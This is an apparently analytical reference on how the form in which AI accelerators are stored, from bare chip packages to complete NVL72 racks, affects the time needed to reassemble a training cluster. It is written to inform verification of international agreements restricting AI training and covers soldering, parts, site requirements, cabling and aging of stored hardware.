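# How storage form affects the time to rebuild an AI training cluster from stored accelerators

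## Forms in which accelerators are stored and what reassembly time measures

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. Most accelerators in large training projects are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, and each has its own fast memory. No single accelerator can train a large model, so developers link thousands of them into a training cluster, which also needs host computers, network switches, electrical power and cooling. An owner can store accelerators at any stage of assembly: as loose chips, as boards or servers with eight GPUs each, or as complete cabinets with 72.

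Such warehouses matter for any international agreement that would restrict the training of powerful AI. Stored accelerators train nothing, so a country could hold a great many and still comply, but the other parties would have to worry about how soon it could put them to use. A stockpile shortens the time a country needs to start restricted training after withdrawing, so a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would allow caps on yearly chip production. But a cap that counts only chips treats loose processors the same as those in finished cabinets, though the loose ones may take months longer to put to use.

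### Breakout time and reassembly time

The term "breakout" comes from nuclear arms control, where it commonly means the time a country would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb (Arms Control Association, *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program*, 2020). That time depends on both the size and the form of the country's stockpile. Before an interim deal in 2013, Iran held about 200 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 20 percent. Estimates put its breakout time at two to three months, because enriching uranium to 20 percent takes about 90 percent of the work needed to reach weapons grade. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran to 300 kilograms enriched to 3.67 percent and about 5,000 centrifuges, which raised the estimate to 12 months.

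The safeguards glossary of the IAEA, the international nuclear inspectorate, lists a "conversion time" for each form of nuclear material, meaning the time needed to turn it into the finished metal parts of a weapon. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal takes 7 to 10 days. Oxides and other unirradiated compounds take one to three weeks, material still inside irradiated fuel takes one to three months, and low-enriched uranium takes three to twelve months. Inspectors use these times to decide how quickly they must be able to detect a diversion. In a similar table for accelerators, complete racks would have among the shortest times and loose chips among the longest.

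For AI, breakout time is the time a party leaving or breaking an agreement needs to reach a prohibited capability. Reassembly time, which is shorter and easier to estimate, runs from the decision to take accelerators out of storage to the first training job across the whole cluster. It is only one component of breakout time, because the training run itself comes afterwards and can add months. In the nuclear case, the Arms Control Association noted that many people mistake breakout time for the time to a finished bomb, although former US officials estimated that the weapons work remaining after breakout would take about a year.

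A longer reassembly time can give other countries more time to respond when a country brings stored accelerators back into service. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower. In the model, the leader can still answer a secret advance if the delays in detecting it and responding add up to less than the time the follower needs to catch up. With Gan's illustrative numbers, the follower needs 12 months at the start of the pause but only 5.74 after two years of compliance, because computing capacity has kept growing. A follower that starts with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. Gan did not model warehouses, and these figures are not forecasts, but a large reserve brought into service would move a country toward the 4.4-month case, and reassembly time would delay that. The delay helps the other side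 only once it notices, so inspectors have the whole reassembly time to act if they see the seals broken on the first day, but less if they first learn of it when trucks reach a data center.

### Levels of assembly

The least assembled form is the packaged chip, in which the silicon that does the arithmetic is joined to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates the advanced packaging and that only three firms make the memory. Someone who holds loose chips therefore already has the parts that are hardest to obtain. The chips still need power at the right voltage, cooling and connections to other hardware before they can do anything.

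A module puts the package on a small circuit board that supplies some of this. In Nvidia's eight-GPU line, a module carries one GPU with its voltage regulators and connectors. In the GB200 line, it carries two GPUs and a host processor, and Nvidia sells it as a "superchip". A module still needs a larger board or tray to hold it, so modules count as loose chips in this reference.

An eight-GPU board, such as Nvidia's HGX, holds eight GPU modules and the switches that link them over NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed connection. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), each GPU on such a board can exchange 600 to 1,800 gigabytes per second with the others, depending on the generation. In a server without the switches, GPUs have to communicate through the host processor at 32 to 64 gigabytes per second, and a model with each layer split across eight of them runs 10 to 30 times slower.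 The board has no host processors, power supplies or fans.

An eight-GPU server also contains the parts needed to run its GPUs. Nvidia's guide to its DGX B300 server lists two Intel processors, two terabytes of system memory, eight network cards for the cluster, 12 power supplies, and fans that push about 1,500 cubic feet of air per minute through the chassis. The server weighs 168 kilograms and draws 14.5 kilowatts. It comes with software installed and will start on its own given power and cool air. To join a cluster, it still needs all the equipment outside the chassis, including network cables, which Nvidia does not supply with it.

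The basic unit of a 72-GPU system is the tray, a flat module that slides into a cabinet. Supermicro's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* data sheet describes a compute tray with four GPUs, two host processors and network cards. The tray cannot run alone, although it looks like a small server. Its power comes from shelves elsewhere in the cabinet, its GPUs connect to the other GPUs through switches in separate trays, and its cold plates (metal plates on the chips, with coolant flowing through them) need an outside pump. Stored trays are therefore further from working than the same number of GPUs stored in eight-GPU servers.

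A complete NVL72 rack contains the trays, switches and power shelves, with fast links connecting all 72 GPUs as one group. It still needs coolant, a heavy power feed and a network to other racks. Reserves in this form will probably become more common. *Mixture-of-Kittens* (2026) lists comparable large groups from AMD, Google and Amazon, and an Nvidia roadmap that leads to groups of 1,152 GPUs.

The last level is the cluster, which consists of many servers or racks, the switches and cables between them, shared storage, and the software that places a job on all of them. At the largest scale, building a cluster is a substantial project in itself. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes jobs that span several data center buildings, with network layers that differ in delay and how much congestion they tolerate.

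### Fast links and liquid cooling

Training needs fast links because a large model does not fit on one GPU. Fan, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism*, ran a model with two trillion parameters on 12,288 GPUs. At two bytes per parameter, its weights alone take four terabytes. A GPU of that generation has 288 gigabytes of memory, so the weights would fill 14 of them, leaving no room for the other data that training requires. Developers therefore split the model across GPUs, which have to exchange partial results in layer after layer and sit idle when their inputs arrive late. The problem is worst in mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few of many sub-networks held on different GPUs. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that bandwidth falls about tenfold once this traffic leaves the fast-linked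 group of GPUs, and that without optimization the exchange can take up to 60 percent of training time. Careful placement recovers some of the loss. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports a 20 percent gain in throughput from keeping such traffic inside single racks. Slower links therefore mostly make training less efficient, which a government in a hurry might accept, but only up to a point. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest narrow links as a safeguard, because groups of chips with very little outside bandwidth could answer users' requests but could not train together efficiently.

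The NVLink connections are also why an NVL72 needs liquid cooling. Nvidia wires them in copper, which carries such fast signals only a short way, so the 72 GPUs have to sit close together. Nine DGX B300 servers hold the same number of GPUs. They produce about 130 kilowatts of heat, need some 13,500 cubic feet of air per minute (6.4 cubic meters a second), and at ten rack units each take up two or three cabinets. An NVL72 produces about as much heat, 125 to 135 kilowatts by Supermicro's figures, in one cabinet 60 centimeters wide and a little over two meters tall. To remove that heat with the same volume of air, fans would have to move the air at nearly five meters a second through the entire front of the cabinet, most of which is solid hardware. Water absorbs more than 3,000 times as much heat as the same volume of air, so about three liters a second, warming by ten degrees Celsius, would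 be enough. Liquid cooling requires pumps, pipes and heat exchangers that an air-cooled hall may not have.

### Hardware time, site time and start-up time

An estimate of reassembly time becomes manageable once it separates work on the accelerators from work on the building. *Hardware time* runs from the decision until the last accelerator stands in place in a working server or rack. It covers release from storage, transport, the purchase or manufacture of missing parts, assembly, and tests of each unit. *Site time* runs from the same decision until a building can power, cool and bear the weight of the full cluster. *Start-up time* begins when both are complete. It goes on connecting and testing the network, loading software and replacing faulty parts, and it ends when the first training job runs on everything at once. As a first approximation:

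**reassembly time = the larger of hardware time and site time, plus start-up time**

Suppose, with invented figures, that the hardware takes 10 weeks and the site 30, with both prepared at the same time, and that start-up then takes 4. The total is 34 weeks. If the owner had stored the accelerators in a more finished form and cut hardware time to 2 weeks, the total would still be 34. On a prepared site, where power, cooling and floor strength are ready before the accelerators arrive, the same change cuts the total from 14 weeks to 6. How much the storage form matters therefore depends on the site, and an inspector cannot judge it from the contents of the warehouse alone.

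The formula takes the larger of the two times rather than their sum because the two jobs can usually be done at the same time. Electricians and pipefitters can lay cable and pipe without the accelerators, and a factory can build servers before the hall is finished. The jobs overlap less if the site's designers have to wait for a choice between air-cooled servers and liquid-cooled racks, if both jobs need the same technicians, or if the owner, to keep the plan secret, delays visible construction until the hardware is ready. The formula then underestimates the total, and in the worst case the two times add up. It can also overestimate the total, because crews can start up the first rows of a cluster while later rows are still arriving, so some of the start-up time overlaps with the hardware time.

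Another reason to estimate site time separately is that it often determines how quickly ordinary commercial projects are finished. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) built a financial model of what makes countries competitive as data center locations and concluded that "time to power is what matters most". The nuclear precedent is less helpful here because the IAEA's conversion times assume that every necessary facility already exists and exclude transport, which in effect sets site time to zero. For accelerators, that assumption gives the shortest plausible warning time. It is a sensible default when an inspector cannot rule out a hidden or dual-purpose site, but it is too pessimistic when no suitable building exists.

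### A reserve of 100,800 GPUs

The later estimates all use one example, a reserve of 100,800 GPUs. The number divides evenly into each storage form.

| Unit in storage | GPUs in each | Units in the reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Packaged chip | 1 | 100,800 |
| GB200 module | 2 | 50,400 |
| NVL72 compute tray | 4 | 25,200 |
| Eight-GPU board or server | 8 | 12,600 |
| NVL72 rack | 72 | 1,400 |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so the reserve is about half a percent of the total. A reserve that small could go missing, since hundreds of thousands to millions of the chips in that count have no known owner. The reserve also has about eight times as many GPUs as Fan and colleagues used for their two-trillion-parameter model. A party in a hurry could start training on the first tenth of its cluster, and the time to the first job across all 100,800 GPUs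 would then overstate the warning time.

The storage form has little effect on how much electricity the cluster draws, but a large effect on how the load can be arranged. By the manufacturers' figures, 1,400 NVL72 racks draw 175 to 189 megawatts and 12,600 DGX-type servers draw about 183, before the network and cooling equipment are counted. Four of these servers fill a typical cabinet and draw 58 kilowatts. If a hall cannot cool that much in one spot, its operator can put one or two servers in each cabinet and use more floor space. Unless its owner removes trays, an NVL72 rack needs 125 kilowatts or more in one place, with liquid cooling to carry away most of the heat.

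A complete rack thus needs the least assembly but has the most demanding building requirements. On a site that already has liquid cooling and heavy power feeds, racks should be the fastest form to rebuild from. If the only available building is an air-cooled hall with enough power, servers might be running training jobs while crews are still installing cooling pipes for the racks. Loose chips have the longest hardware time in either building, but if the site needs a year of work, even loose chips may be ready before the site is.

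## Turning loose chips into working servers

How long loose chips take to become servers depends first on whether they are bare packages or finished modules, since an inventory could list either as loose. A factory has to solder a bare package to a circuit board to make a module, which a technician can then fasten to an eight-GPU board with a torque screwdriver. Mounting 100,800 finished modules requires 12,600 matching boards and some weeks of hand work. Starting from bare packages also requires an electronics factory, the design of Nvidia's module and the programs to test it.

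### Soldering bare packages

The factory first checks that the packages are dry. Their plastic parts slowly absorb moisture from the air, which does little harm until soldering heats the whole package above 200 °C. The water then turns to vapor, and its pressure can crack the package or separate its layers. Engineers call this "popcorning" because in the worst cases the package bulges and cracks with a pop. Two electronics industry bodies, IPC and JEDEC, publish joint standards for preventing it. Their *Moisture/Reflow Sensitivity Classification for Nonhermetic Surface Mount Devices* (J-STD-020, 2014, replaced by a 2022 edition) sorts packages by how much exposure they tolerate. Its companion, J-STD-033, covers storage and handling.

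Under the IPC/JEDEC standard J-STD-033, *Handling, Packing, Shipping and Use of Moisture, Reflow, and Process Sensitive Devices* (2018), the manufacturer seals chip packages in a moisture-barrier bag with a drying agent and a card whose spots change color as humidity rises. The sealed bag has a shelf life of at least 12 months, but the chips do not expire when it ends. If the card in an older bag still reads dry, a factory can solder the packages as usual, although other kinds of aging might still affect them. Storage in a cabinet that holds humidity at 5 percent or less counts as storage in a sealed bag with unlimited shelf life. A careful owner can probably keep bare packages for years, so an inspector should not assume a reserve is unusable because the dates on its bags have passed.

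Once someone opens the bag, the packages have a limited "floor life" in factory air, which the standard assumes is at most 30 °C and 60 percent humidity. The limit is a year for packages rated level 2, four weeks for level 2a, 168 hours for level 3, 72 hours for level 4, 48 hours for level 5 and 24 hours for level 5a. Level 1 packages have no limit, and level 6 packages always need baking before use. Tests of a similar product suggest that Nvidia's GPUs might be level 4. Gandhi, Ang and colleagues, in *2.5D FPGA-HBM Integration Challenges* (2017), tested a Xilinx chip that shares a 55-millimeter package with stacked memory, and they prepared it to that level. A factory would then have 72 hours after opening a bag to finish all soldering on its packages, including repairs.

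If packages are exposed to air for too long, the factory has to bake them dry. For a package more than 17 millimeters on a side, or one with stacked chips inside, IPC/JEDEC specify a bake of 96 hours at 125 °C if exposure exceeds the limit by more than 72 hours. Nvidia's GPUs meet both conditions. A smaller overrun requires about 48 hours if the package is more than two millimeters thick. Some packages need longer because metal layers inside them trap moisture. Baking also oxidizes the contacts and makes them harder to solder, so IPC/JEDEC advise a total of no more than 96 hours above 90 °C. A batch can therefore have the full bake only once. If it gets damp again, the factory has to consult the supplier or accept a higher risk of bad joints.

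With enough ovens, baking adds about four days to the schedule, because later batches can dry while the factory solders earlier ones. A line that solders 1,000 packages a day needs oven space for 4,000. The factory also has to time the baking to match the soldering, because a dry package rated at moisture sensitivity level 4 needs drying again after three days in factory air.

A printer spreads solder paste through a stencil onto the module's empty circuit board, and a placement machine sets the package and the smaller components on the paste. The board then passes through an oven that melts the paste, a step called reflow. In IPC/JEDEC's test profile for lead-free solder, the package warms for one to two minutes between 150 and 200 °C and then spends 60 to 150 seconds above 217 °C, where the solder is liquid. A package as large as a GPU must stay at or below 245 °C, so every joint under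 it has to melt within a 28-degree range, even though the joints at the center heat more slowly than those at the edge. Heating from room temperature to the peak takes at most eight minutes, but a new line needs trial runs to find settings that work for a particular board.

The solder joints form a grid beneath the package, hidden from cameras, so the factory X-rays them for gaps and for solder bridging two contacts. A first electrical test at low power finds short circuits and dead chips. Technicians must then fit a heat sink or cold plate before any test at full load, because a B300 GPU gives off up to 1,100 watts of heat.

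### Cracks, bad joints and low yield

A cracked package is the most obvious sign of failed assembly. In IPC/JEDEC's classification tests, any external crack visible at 40 times magnification counts as a failure. Detecting layers that have separated inside the package requires an acoustic microscope, which forms an image from ultrasound. Some separation is harmless, so a factory without the manufacturer's reliability data may scrap good parts or pass bad ones.

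Large packages are prone to bad solder joints because they bend as they heat. These joints show up on the X-ray or in the electrical test. The Xilinx package that Gandhi and colleagues describe was up to 0.3 millimeters out of flat even at room temperature. If a corner lifts during reflow, the joint there may never form. But a factory that controls the process can make durable joints on such parts. In a test of 16 boards cycled between 0 and 100 °C, the first failure came after 4,497 cycles, with cracks in the solder balls at the corners of the package. Those boards came from an experienced manufacturer working on its own product, so the result is weak evidence of how an improvised line would perform.

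A faulty process also lowers the yield, the share of modules that pass the final test. Yield matters more to the owner of a reserve than to an ordinary manufacturer, because the owner may be unable to buy replacement chips. The 100,800-GPU reserve would have 1,008 failures at a yield of 99 percent and 10,080 at 90 percent, enough to fill 140 NVL72 racks. Repair can recover some of them, but IPC/JEDEC limit each package to three rounds of soldering heat unless the supplier agrees to more. Removal counts as one round, so a package that a factory has soldered, removed and soldered again has reached the limit. The factory may also have to bake the whole board before a repair, and some capacitors and batteries cannot withstand baking at 125 °C.

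An owner with time would therefore solder a small batch, wait for the test results and correct the process before risking the rest, while an owner in a hurry could skip the trial and accept the losses. When estimating warning time, an inspector should assume the owner will skip the trial, unless the owner has too few chips to spare any.

### Fastening finished modules

A finished module needs no further soldering, so moisture limits do not delay its installation. Lenovo's *Install a GPU*, a service guide for a B300 server, tells technicians to inspect the connectors and sockets, position the module with a jig and tighten it with torque screwdrivers. The GPU and its heat sink are a single part. In Lenovo's B200 version, two guide holes on the board help align the module. Liquid-cooled modules take more care. Lenovo's *Install front B200 GPU* calls for fresh heat-conducting material, putty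 pads and a special service kit, which the owner of a stockpile would need in bulk.

The eight-GPU board attaches to the server with 17 screws, according to Lenovo's *Install the GPU baseboard*. All this work is skilled but ordinary, though manufacturers do not always expect customers to do it. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 Service Manual* has chapters on replacing fans, memory and power supplies, but none on replacing a GPU module.

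If a technician needs 15 minutes to unpack, inspect and fasten one module, the whole reserve would take 25,200 hours of labor. A hundred technicians working eight-hour shifts would finish in 32 working days, and 300 would finish in 11. The 15 minutes is an assumption, but even at twice that, a few hundred people could finish in about a month. Poor storage would slow the work, since Lenovo tells technicians not to use a module with damaged connectors or a board with debris in its sockets. For modules, then, the hardware time depends mostly on whether the owner also has the boards and servers to put them in.

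### Boards, switches and other missing parts

The table multiplies the parts that Nvidia lists for a DGX B300 by the 12,600 servers in the example.

| Part | Per server | For the reserve | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink switch chip | 2 | 25,200 | Nvidia |
| Host processor | 2 | 25,200 | Intel; AMD in some other servers |
| ConnectX-8 network card | 8 | 100,800 | Nvidia |
| BlueField-3 network and storage card | 2 | 25,200 | Nvidia |
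| Power supply | 12 | 151,200 | Depends on the server design |

The servers also need several kinds of circuit boards. GPUs stored as bare packages require 100,800 module boards, each with its own voltage regulators. A GPU's core runs at roughly one volt, so at 1,100 watts the regulators must supply about a thousand amperes. They must sit within centimeters of the chip because a current that large loses too much power over a longer path. GPUs stored in either form, as bare packages or as modules, also require 12,600 eight-GPU boards, plus motherboards for the host processors.

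NVLink switches are the hardest of these parts to replace, because Nvidia controls the design of the link. An owner could build servers without them, but large models would run much more slowly. Network cards are also hard to replace. In the DGX B300 they sit in the same tray as the GPUs and connect to them directly, so another company's card would require a different board. Host processors are easier to find. Supermicro's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture Solutions* (2025) offers B300 servers with either Intel or AMD processors, although each brand needs its own motherboard.

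Firmware, the permanent software inside each device, is a less obvious requirement. Nvidia supplies it for the GPUs, switches and network cards, and Lenovo warns that a replaced GPU may need a firmware or driver update. An owner who expects Nvidia to withdraw support can store copies in advance, which costs almost nothing and leaves nothing for an inspector to see.

The wait for parts may be the largest item in the whole hardware estimate, but neither Nvidia's guide nor Supermicro's catalog gives delivery times, so an inspector has to treat the wait as a separate assumption. If the owner has stored boards, switches and servers in another building, the wait is zero. If the owner has to order them, the wait equals the longest delivery time, because the orders run at the same time. If Nvidia refuses to sell or its government blocks the sale, commercial delivery times no longer apply, and the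 owner has to take parts from existing servers, smuggle them or design substitutes. Assuming a 16-week wait for switches, 300 technicians could fasten every module in about a tenth of that time. An inspector may thus learn more about warning time by counting empty eight-GPU boards than by counting modules.

### Why a Grace Blackwell board is harder to recreate

Each GB200 or GB300 module combines two GPUs with an Nvidia-designed host processor called Grace. Each module also has 480 gigabytes of memory for the processor, according to Supermicro's figures for a two-module tray. An eight-GPU server puts the GPUs and host processors on separate boards, so one factory can build the GPU modules while another builds the motherboards, and a technician can replace a failed host processor without touching a GPU.

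To recreate a Grace Blackwell module from bare packages, a factory has to mount all the parts correctly on one board. It also needs 50,400 Grace processors for the reserve, and it cannot replace them with Intel or AMD chips because the board's design depends on Grace's fast link to the GPUs. Failures also hold up more GPUs. Suppose the factory solders three large packages to each board and each attempt succeeds 99 percent of the time. Only 97 percent of the boards would then have three good packages. About 1,500 boards would fail, holding up almost 3,000 GPUs, compared with about 1,000 if each GPU had its own module.

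Supermicro lists B300 GPUs in eight-GPU servers and in GB300 racks. If the bare packages are interchangeable, an owner in a hurry would choose the eight-GPU design. An owner of finished Grace Blackwell modules has already passed the hardest step but still needs trays, cold plates and NVLink switches. A smaller Supermicro system, the GB200 NVL4, links four GPUs without separate switch trays, at 600 gigabytes per second instead of 1,800. An owner who is short of switches might be able to use it, if modules made for an NVL72 tray fit.

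### How fast factories could build the servers

Supermicro puts its worldwide capacity at more than 5,000 racks a month. This is a marketing figure for what its plants could produce, and it includes racks much simpler than those for AI training, so it works best as an upper limit for a single large manufacturer. For the slower rate, the table assumes 500 racks a month, roughly what an owner might get from one converted plant or from a tenth of Supermicro's capacity. The table counts a month as 30 days.

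| Server type | GPUs per rack | Racks for the reserve | At 5,000 racks a month | At 500 racks a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled eight-GPU | 32 | 3,150 | 19 days | 189 days |
| Liquid-cooled eight-GPU | 64 | 1,575 | 9 days | 95 days |
| NVL72 | 72 | 1,400 | 8 days | 84 days |

The denser designs look faster only because the rate is measured in racks. A rack with eight liquid-cooled servers takes more work than one with four air-cooled servers, so the first row is the safest guide to the time for eight-GPU servers. That row gives about three weeks at the fast rate and a little over six months at the slow one. Both figures assume that every part is on hand when production starts and that the plant does no other work. An owner who only wants working servers, and will complete and install them at the data center, can skip some of the work Supermicro does to deliver a full rack.

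Bare packages could slow the rebuild, because the module line has to keep pace with the server plant. At the fast rate, the plant builds air-cooled racks containing 160,000 GPUs a month, or about 5,300 a day. The module line would have to solder one package every 16 seconds, which a few parallel lines could manage. If every package needed the full bake, the ovens would have to hold more than 21,000 at a time. Testing is harder to speed up. If each module spends two hours on a test station, the factory needs about 440 stations running around the clock at the fast rate, or 44 at the slow rate. Each station needs power, cooling, and Nvidia's test software or a substitute. An owner without access to Nvidia's suppliers would also have to build the stations, and could not trust their results until the stations had correctly sorted some modules already known to be good or bad.

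## Reinstalling eight-GPU servers

Complete eight-GPU servers need far less work than loose chips. A crew has to carry each one to a rack, connect it to power and the network, update its software and test it, which takes a few hours per server. But an inventory that lists only "eight-GPU units" could mean either complete servers or bare eight-GPU boards, which cannot run by themselves.

### What a stored board still needs

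Supermicro's air-cooled server for the B300 board supplies the parts the board lacks: a chassis with cooling, two host processors, up to 32 memory modules and six 6.6-kilowatt power supplies, three of which are spare. If the owner has matching servers that lack only the board, workers just have to move the board into place with a lifting device, fasten the screws and attach the connectors. If two people take an hour per board, installing the 12,600 boards in the example reserve would take 25,200 hours of labor, as much as fastening all the GPU modules to the boards. An owner without such servers has to wait for a factory to build them, just as an owner of loose modules does.

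The GPUs in a DGX B300 sit on a tray that slides out of the back on rails, and the motherboard has its own tray. An owner could therefore store the GPU trays in one building and the rest of the servers in another. A declaration that covers only accelerators would omit the second building, even though its contents might save the owner months of waiting for parts.

Even a complete server may lack power supplies. Nvidia sells the DGX B300 in two versions. The 168-kilogram version has 12 power supplies and runs on ordinary alternating current. The other weighs 123 kilograms and draws 54-volt direct current from a busbar, a metal bar at the back of the rack. Nvidia does not include the power shelves that feed the busbar. Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*, a reference design for clusters of these servers, recommends the alternating-current version for older data centers that cannot install busbars.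 An owner who wants to use whatever building is available would choose that version, and the rest of this section assumes it.

### From pallet to working server

A boxed DGX B300 weighs 208 kilograms and covers about 0.84 square meters of floor. The whole reserve would weigh 2,600 tonnes and cover some 10,600 square meters in a single layer. At 40 boxes per truck, moving it would take 315 truckloads. Nvidia's *Planning a Data Center Deployment*, written for the earlier DGX H100, calls for a loading dock or a lift, and a receiving room outside the data hall for removing all packaging. A reserve this large could exceed that room's capacity. Unpacking 1,200 servers a day would mean opening a box every 72 seconds around the clock.

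Technicians then look for bent connectors, loose parts and missing accessories. A missing accessory can stop the work even if the server is undamaged. Nvidia's *Rack Mount Kit Replacement* describes the shelf that holds a DGX B300 in its rack. A technician uses a printed template to place the nuts, clips the shelf to the rack's posts and fastens it with one type of screw at the front and another at the back. If the technician uses the wrong screws at the front, the server does not sit flush and is hard to secure. An owner who has thrown away the rack mount kits needs 12,600 new ones.

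Crews must anchor each rack before loading it, and they fill it from the bottom so it does not tip over. For its eight-GPU server, Lenovo requires two people and a lift that can hold 181 kilograms, and allows at most four servers in a rack. That lift would also be strong enough for a DGX B300. Lifts may be harder to find than workers, because ordinary servers are light enough to mount by hand.

Each server has 12 power cords, one for each power supply, and needs 200 to 240 volts. The cords are 1.2 meters long, so the power outlets have to be in or right beside the rack. Nvidia warns against other cords because of the risk of shock or fire. Substitutes with the same rating would probably work, but the reserve needs 151,200 cords.

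Network cabling is a larger job. Each server has eight ports for the cluster network, four for storage and management, and one for remote control. In Nvidia's reference design for 1,296 servers, 10,368 cables run from the servers to a first layer of switches, and another 10,368 run from there to a second layer. That design uses every port on the second layer, so a reserve almost ten times as large needs a third layer. If each layer needs as many cables as the first, the reserve's cluster network needs about 300,000 cables. Crews can lay most of them before the servers arrive if they know where each server will stand.

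When a server first starts, a technician accepts the software license, creates the accounts and sets up the network connection. According to Nvidia's user guide, the warranty is void unless engineers from Nvidia or one of its partners install the server. Losing the warranty would do little to deter a government that is leaving a treaty. The guide also lists the setup steps and explains how to update firmware over the network, so a small team can update thousands of servers at once. One of the standard checks downloads software from Nvidia, so an owner who expects to lose access needs a local copy.

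Nvidia recommends a stress test before a server goes into service, with the GPUs, host processors, memory and drives under load for about 20 minutes. Testing the reserve one server at a time would take 175 days, but testing it in groups of 1,000 would take less than five hours of test time. The hall must be able to power and cool each group at full load. If a technician has to reinstall the operating system, the server may spend up to an hour copying it to a second drive, but the server can do other work meanwhile.

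The lifting and cabling therefore take most of the time. Suppose two people with a lift need two hours to unpack, mount and connect a server. With 100 lifts in use around the clock, crews would install the whole reserve in 11 days. On a single eight-hour shift, they would need 32 working days. If the first trucks arrive within a few days and later deliveries keep pace, the hardware time for complete servers is two to seven weeks. The two hours are an assumption, which an inspector could improve by timing a crew as it installs a few dozen servers.

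### Choosing how many servers go in a rack

The owner of eight-GPU servers can choose how densely to pack them, unlike the owner of an NVL72. The table uses the DGX B300's 14.5 kilowatts for every eight-GPU server. Liquid-cooled servers need less fan power, so they probably draw a little less.

| Layout | GPUs per rack | Load per rack | Racks for the reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| One air-cooled server | 8 | 14.5 kW | 12,600 |
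| Two air-cooled servers | 16 | 29 kW | 6,300 |
| Four air-cooled servers | 32 | 58 kW | 3,150 |
| Eight liquid-cooled servers | 64 | 116 kW | 1,575 |
| GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 132–140 kW | 1,400 |

Some eight-GPU servers are no easier to house than an NVL72. Supermicro's densest design puts 18 liquid-cooled servers in one rack, which by the same arithmetic would draw about 261 kilowatts, nearly twice as much as an NVL72. Liquid-cooled servers also need pumps and pipes, so their owner cannot simply spread them through an air-cooled hall. An inventory should therefore record the type of cooling as well as the number of GPUs.

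In an air-cooled hall, the supply of cold air to each rack usually limits how many servers the rack can hold. A DGX B300 moves 1,500 cubic feet of air a minute with its fans at 70 percent, and at full load the air leaves about 17 °C warmer. Four servers in one rack need 6,000 cubic feet a minute, with intake air no warmer than 30 °C. If the hall cannot deliver this, the operator has to spread the servers across more racks. Nvidia's planning guide describes this tradeoff for the DGX H100, where limited cooling means using more floor space. A group of 32 of those servers can fill 8, 16 or 32 racks, and it draws 326 kilowatts in every case.

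Supermicro's air-cooled rack covers about one square meter, and three square meters is a reasonable allowance once a share of the aisles is included. The reserve would then fill 9,450 square meters at four servers per rack, or 37,800 at one per rack, which is more than five soccer fields. At one server per rack, the owner would also need four times as many racks and outlets, but both are ordinary products that many companies make.

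Spreading the servers out lengthens the cables between them and the first switches but does not change their number. Nvidia limits InfiniBand cables made of multimode fiber, the cheaper kind for short distances, to 50 meters. Nvidia's *Interrupted Rack Layouts* advises 30 meters for the best performance. In the reference design, 72 servers share one set of switches. If each rack is 75 centimeters wide, the servers form a row 13.5 meters long at four per rack and 54 meters long at one per rack. A cable from end to end of the longer row would exceed the 50-meter limit. An installer can avoid this by splitting the row in two and putting the switches in the middle.

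Links between the switch layers cross the hall, and in a cluster this size many are longer than 50 meters in either layout. Those links need single-mode fiber, which carries signals much farther. Panduit, a cabling manufacturer, lists transceivers for both kinds of fiber for Nvidia's 800-gigabit networks. So the spread-out layout mainly requires some longer cables and a new cabling plan. Nvidia notes that longer distances might add delay, but its list of permitted changes to its cluster design includes the number of servers per rack and the length of the cables.

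The risk to the schedule comes from choosing the layout late. If the owner stored cables for four servers per rack and the only available hall can cool only one server per rack, many of the cables will be too short. Cables sized for the sparser layout fit either one, with some slack to coil up. Large stocks of long cables and empty racks may suggest to an inspector that the owner intends to use an ordinary air-cooled building.

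The reserve needs 183 megawatts in any layout, and few existing halls have that much power, even if they have the floor space. An owner could split the reserve across several buildings, but training would then depend on slower links between them.

### What ages in a stored server

Nvidia's specifications for the DGX B300 give an operating temperature range but no shelf life, and the moisture limits for bare packages no longer matter once a factory has soldered them. An inspector therefore cannot name a date after which a stored server no longer counts, and has to consider each part separately.

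Some effects of storage are well established. A lithium coin-cell battery keeps a server's clock running while the power is off, but it eventually runs down. The server may then start with the wrong date or lose some of its settings. Nvidia's *Safety* instructions for the DGX B300 cover replacing this battery and warn that it could explode if installed wrongly. If each replacement takes ten minutes, 100 technicians could do the whole reserve in under three days. Flash drives also lose data if they go without power for long enough, and heavily used or warm drives lose it sooner. The owner can then reinstall the software if they have kept a good copy.

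Aluminum electrolytic capacitors, which smooth the current in power supplies, also deteriorate in storage. A thin oxide film insulates their two sides. Without voltage, the film slowly breaks down, and the capacitor leaks more current when the power returns. Manufacturers commonly advise reconditioning capacitors after two or three years in storage by raising the voltage gradually. These limits are cautious, and many capacitors stored for longer still work. However, technicians cannot easily recondition the ones in a DGX B300, because Nvidia forbids opening its power supplies.

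Each server has 12 power supplies but needs only six to run. If a tenth of the reserve's power supplies failed at random, on average fewer than one server would have fewer than six left. Failures might not be random, since supplies from the same batch could share a defect. Even then, the owner could move working supplies between servers and run the servers without spares. A government in a hurry would probably accept the extra breakdowns this would cause.

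Certificates, the digital documents that prove a device's identity, expire on a fixed date whether or not the server is in use. An expired certificate can disrupt the encrypted connection that administrators use to control a server remotely. Nvidia's guide explains how to make and load a new one, so the fix takes little time, though it may be harder if a program accepts only certificates from Nvidia. A dead clock battery can cause the same problem, because a valid certificate appears invalid when the server's date is wrong.

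Firmware does not decay in storage, but it may not support newer equipment. The firmware on a DGX B300's network cards determines which cables and transceivers they support, so cables bought years later may not work until a technician updates the firmware. The owner can prevent this by storing tested cables with the servers.

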